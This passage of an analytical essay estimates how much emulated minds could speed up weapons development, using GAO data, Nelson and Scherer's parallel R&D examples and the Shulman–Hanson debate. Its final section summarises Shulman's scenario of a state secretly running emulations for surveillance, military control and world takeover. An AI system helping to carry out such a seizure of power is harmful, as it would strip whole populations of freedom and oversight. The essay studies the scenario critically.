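Lavelle adds that designers need information from the battlefield. In the Second World War, the P-51 Mustang fighter initially had poor range and performed badly at altitude. Pilots reported the problems and engineers fitted a different engine. Fast emulations might have designed the change in hours, but only after pilots had flown the aircraft in combat and reported what was wrong.

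The article also suggests that military innovation could take weeks instead of decades. This is hard to reconcile with the physical bottlenecks it lists, unless a state builds the necessary factories and test sites in advance, as Lavelle recommends. A state preparing for emulations might gain more from a second test range than from more computers.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The average will probably rise, because several programmes are postponing intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates.

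GAO does not say how much of the 12 years is spent thinking. Some of it is spent waiting for decisions, which a government in a hurry could make faster. Some of the delay comes from starting programmes too early. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered a fast track meant to last five years while they still relied on immature technologies. Developing those technologies takes both thought and tests, so emulations could shorten only part of the delay.

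The next table shows how the division between thinking and waiting affects a programme that would last 12 years at human speed, assuming enough hardware that the divisible work takes almost no time.

| Waiting (R) | Dependent chain (L) | Total at s = 4 | Total at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 years | 3.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 years | 9 years | 5.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 6 years | 6 years | 7.5 years | 6.0 years |
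| 9 years | 3 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |

In every row, running at four times human speed saves three quarters of the time that unlimited speed would save. Increasing the speed further to s = 1,000 saves nearly three more years if the programme is mostly thinking, but only nine more months if it is mostly waiting. Software would be nearer the top of the table, and aircraft, missiles and nuclear devices nearer the bottom.

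### Preparing several designs for each round of tests

An owner who cannot shorten a round of tests can still learn more from it by testing several designs at once. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found the case for parallel projects clearest when the US Air Force was seeking a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach was best, and could build prototypes for little compared with the cost of the whole system.

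In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) explains a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which the air force knows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. An air force that builds several prototypes continues with a good one if there is one.

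With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The table extends the calculation to more prototypes.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46.5 months |
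| Five at once | $104 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype saves both time and money. Further prototypes save time but cost more, and three is the best number if each month of delay costs the air force $1 million. Scherer added the last row to show an option Nelson had left out, in which the air force abandons a poor design and starts again. This option costs the least but takes the longest.

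If half of every period in this example is thinking, and emulations run fast enough to make that half negligible, the expected time with one prototype falls from 58 months to 29. With five prototypes, it falls to about 21 months. Faster thinking saves more time here than extra prototypes do, but using both saves the most.

If the hardware an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, one emulation running five times as fast could prepare five designs in the same time as five copies on the same hardware. Only the building and testing have to happen in parallel.

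Scherer also warns that a single organisation may favour the same broad approaches in all its trials, which makes additional trials less valuable on average. Designs from a single emulated engineer would probably overlap in this way, so emulating several engineers would make better use of each round.

### How many designs to test at once

The number of designs in each round depends on how much the owner would pay to finish sooner. In their 1962 study of American weapons programmes, Merton Peck and Scherer described three ways to save time at extra cost:

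1. Assign more skilled people, although each adds less than the one before.
2. Start a later step before the earlier tests have provided all their information.
3. Pursue several approaches at once.

They argued that the more valuable a finished weapon is, the faster a state should develop it. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks Schriever was stressing overheads, which grow the longer a project lasts. An owner of emulations can avoid some overheads by pausing the emulations while they wait, so delay would cost less than with a salaried workforce.

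In a 1966 paper, Scherer worked out the cheapest way to schedule trials that each have a 5% chance of success, if the state wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six rounds. The best plan runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 trials per round, and stops after the first round with a success. On average, it takes about 23 trials and 2.9 rounds. Running all 60 trials at once takes one round. If a round lasts six months, the owner would save about 11 months on average by running about 37 more trials.

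This calculation assumes that nobody learns from failures. Scherer finds that the case for testing in successive rounds is stronger if failures help designers improve later attempts. Suppose each round needs six months of tests, followed by six months of thinking about the results in which each step depends on the one before. At human speed, the owner can complete three rounds in three years. At s = 100, the thinking takes less than two days, so the owner can complete almost six. Extra copies let the owner prepare more designs for each round, but they cannot make the next round start sooner.

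The atomic bomb project is the best-known example of parallel research. According to Scherer, American officials at first supported five ways of producing the bomb's nuclear material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. They took four into production and pursued two bomb designs until the end of the war. The officials' ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One of the methods they favoured in December 1941 proved unworkable, and the government cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

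More thinking might have helped the officials rank the methods sooner, but they could presumably learn some of what they needed only by building and running equipment. Emulations might have produced better plans for each method in days, but the government would still have had to pay for several plants.

### Shulman's state and the replies

Shulman, Hanson and the 2026 memo that estimated one emulation would need 20,000 chips disagree about how much emulations would help a state, largely because they make different assumptions about hardware, what it takes to run emulations faster, and waiting. None gives a value for R in weapons research, so the last column shows the nearest equivalent from each.

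| | Hardware budget (B) | Cost of speed (α) | Waiting (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Many millions | About 1, even at very high speeds | Days to set up new infrastructure |
| Hanson | Grows as factories build more hardware | About 1 up to a million times human speed | Limits some fields, but spending more can offset moderate delays |
| The 2026 memo | About 20 with 1% of the world's AI chips | Rises steeply near five times human speed | Months or more for physical work on brain tissue |

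Shulman set out his view in the 2008 exchange with Hanson, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints with many of the comments. He imagined a state that controls a large share of the world's computers and secretly develops emulations, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. It scans only experts whose loyalty it trusts. Some of their copies operate military robots and others watch the population, so the state is safe from rebellion. Any foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Other copies improve the emulation software, and the state soon extends its control to the rest of the world.

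He argues in his Overcoming Bias post that numbers matter a great deal. A project with a few thousand employees of mixed ability had already made good progress, so millions of copies of the best experts should make much more, even with diminishing returns. Software improvements also let the same hardware run more researchers. A 10% gain adds 100 workers to a workforce of a thousand, but a million to a workforce of ten million.

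This argument works best for research on emulation software, which involves few physical tests. It is much weaker for weapons. In the invented programme, five million copies at human speed would take five years. That is only about 18 days less than 100,000 copies would take, because extra copies can't shorten the four years of dependent thinking or the year of tests. At s = 1,000, the same hardware would finish in just over a year.

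In Shulman's post, the state runs millions of copies at human speed from the start, but in the comments he describes workers running a thousand or a million times faster than people. He expects these workers to set up new infrastructure within days, which assumes, without giving a reason, that factories and construction can move almost as fast as software.

Hanson agrees that races favour fast minds, but he doubts that one project would get far enough ahead to take over the world. He thinks emulation is like most other technologies that let their owners undercut competitors, and unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war.

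Hanson also disputed that cheap emulations would give their owner a lasting advantage in research. He argued that the profits would make the owner richer, but anyone else with money could invest in research too. Yudkowsky replied that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson answered that using an emulation for research has an opportunity cost. If the owner could rent it out for $100 an hour, using it for their own research costs them $100 an hour in lost income, however little it costs to run.

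Hanson's answer is convincing if owners sell emulation labour on an open market, because rivals can then hire it too. It doesn't apply to a state that keeps its emulations secret and doesn't rent them out. Shulman expected governments to take over any firm that developed the technology, in which case rivals could not hire its emulations.

They disagreed about war as well. Hanson thought wars were rare and becoming rarer, and that states that expect total war may cause it. James Miller replied that war is rare mainly because states lose more than they gain from it, and that emulations might change this. Shulman said peace was possible, but in an unstable arms race it would require either treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading state. In his 2010 paper, he adds that a large enough economic or technological lead could let one power disarm the others.

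Whether a state could turn a short lead into a weapon depends heavily on R. If the lead is one year, as Hanson suggests, the state cannot finish the invented programme in time because the tests alone take a year. If the tests took only six months, a budget of B = 20,000 at s = 16 would be just enough with proportional cost, since the chain and the divisible work would each take three months. At human speed, no number of copies would be enough. A short lead therefore makes speed more valuable, but only for weapons that need little testing.

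Judging by the 2026 memo, such a programme seems out of reach with present-day chips. 1% of the world's AI chips could run 20 emulations, which would take 64 years to finish the invented programme at s = 4. All of the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations, which would take 7.5 years at human speed, or 2.6 years at s = 4 by using the chips' idle arithmetic capacity.

A state with so few emulations would do better to use them alongside human scientists. A thousand scientists would take ten years to finish the programme without emulations. If one emulation at s = 4 worked through the dependent chain for them, they would finish in seven. Renting its 20,000 chips for the year this takes would cost about $350 million. The emulation would save less time if the scientists could do the divisible work while the chain was in progress, or if it often had to wait for them.

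The memo's author doubts that anyone would use emulations for ordinary intellectual work. The author expects advanced AI to arrive first and to do almost any thinking task better and more cheaply, leaving emulations only the work that specifically requires a human mind. A state that could use such AI for weapons research would have little reason to use emulations, but it would still have to wait for the same factories and tests.
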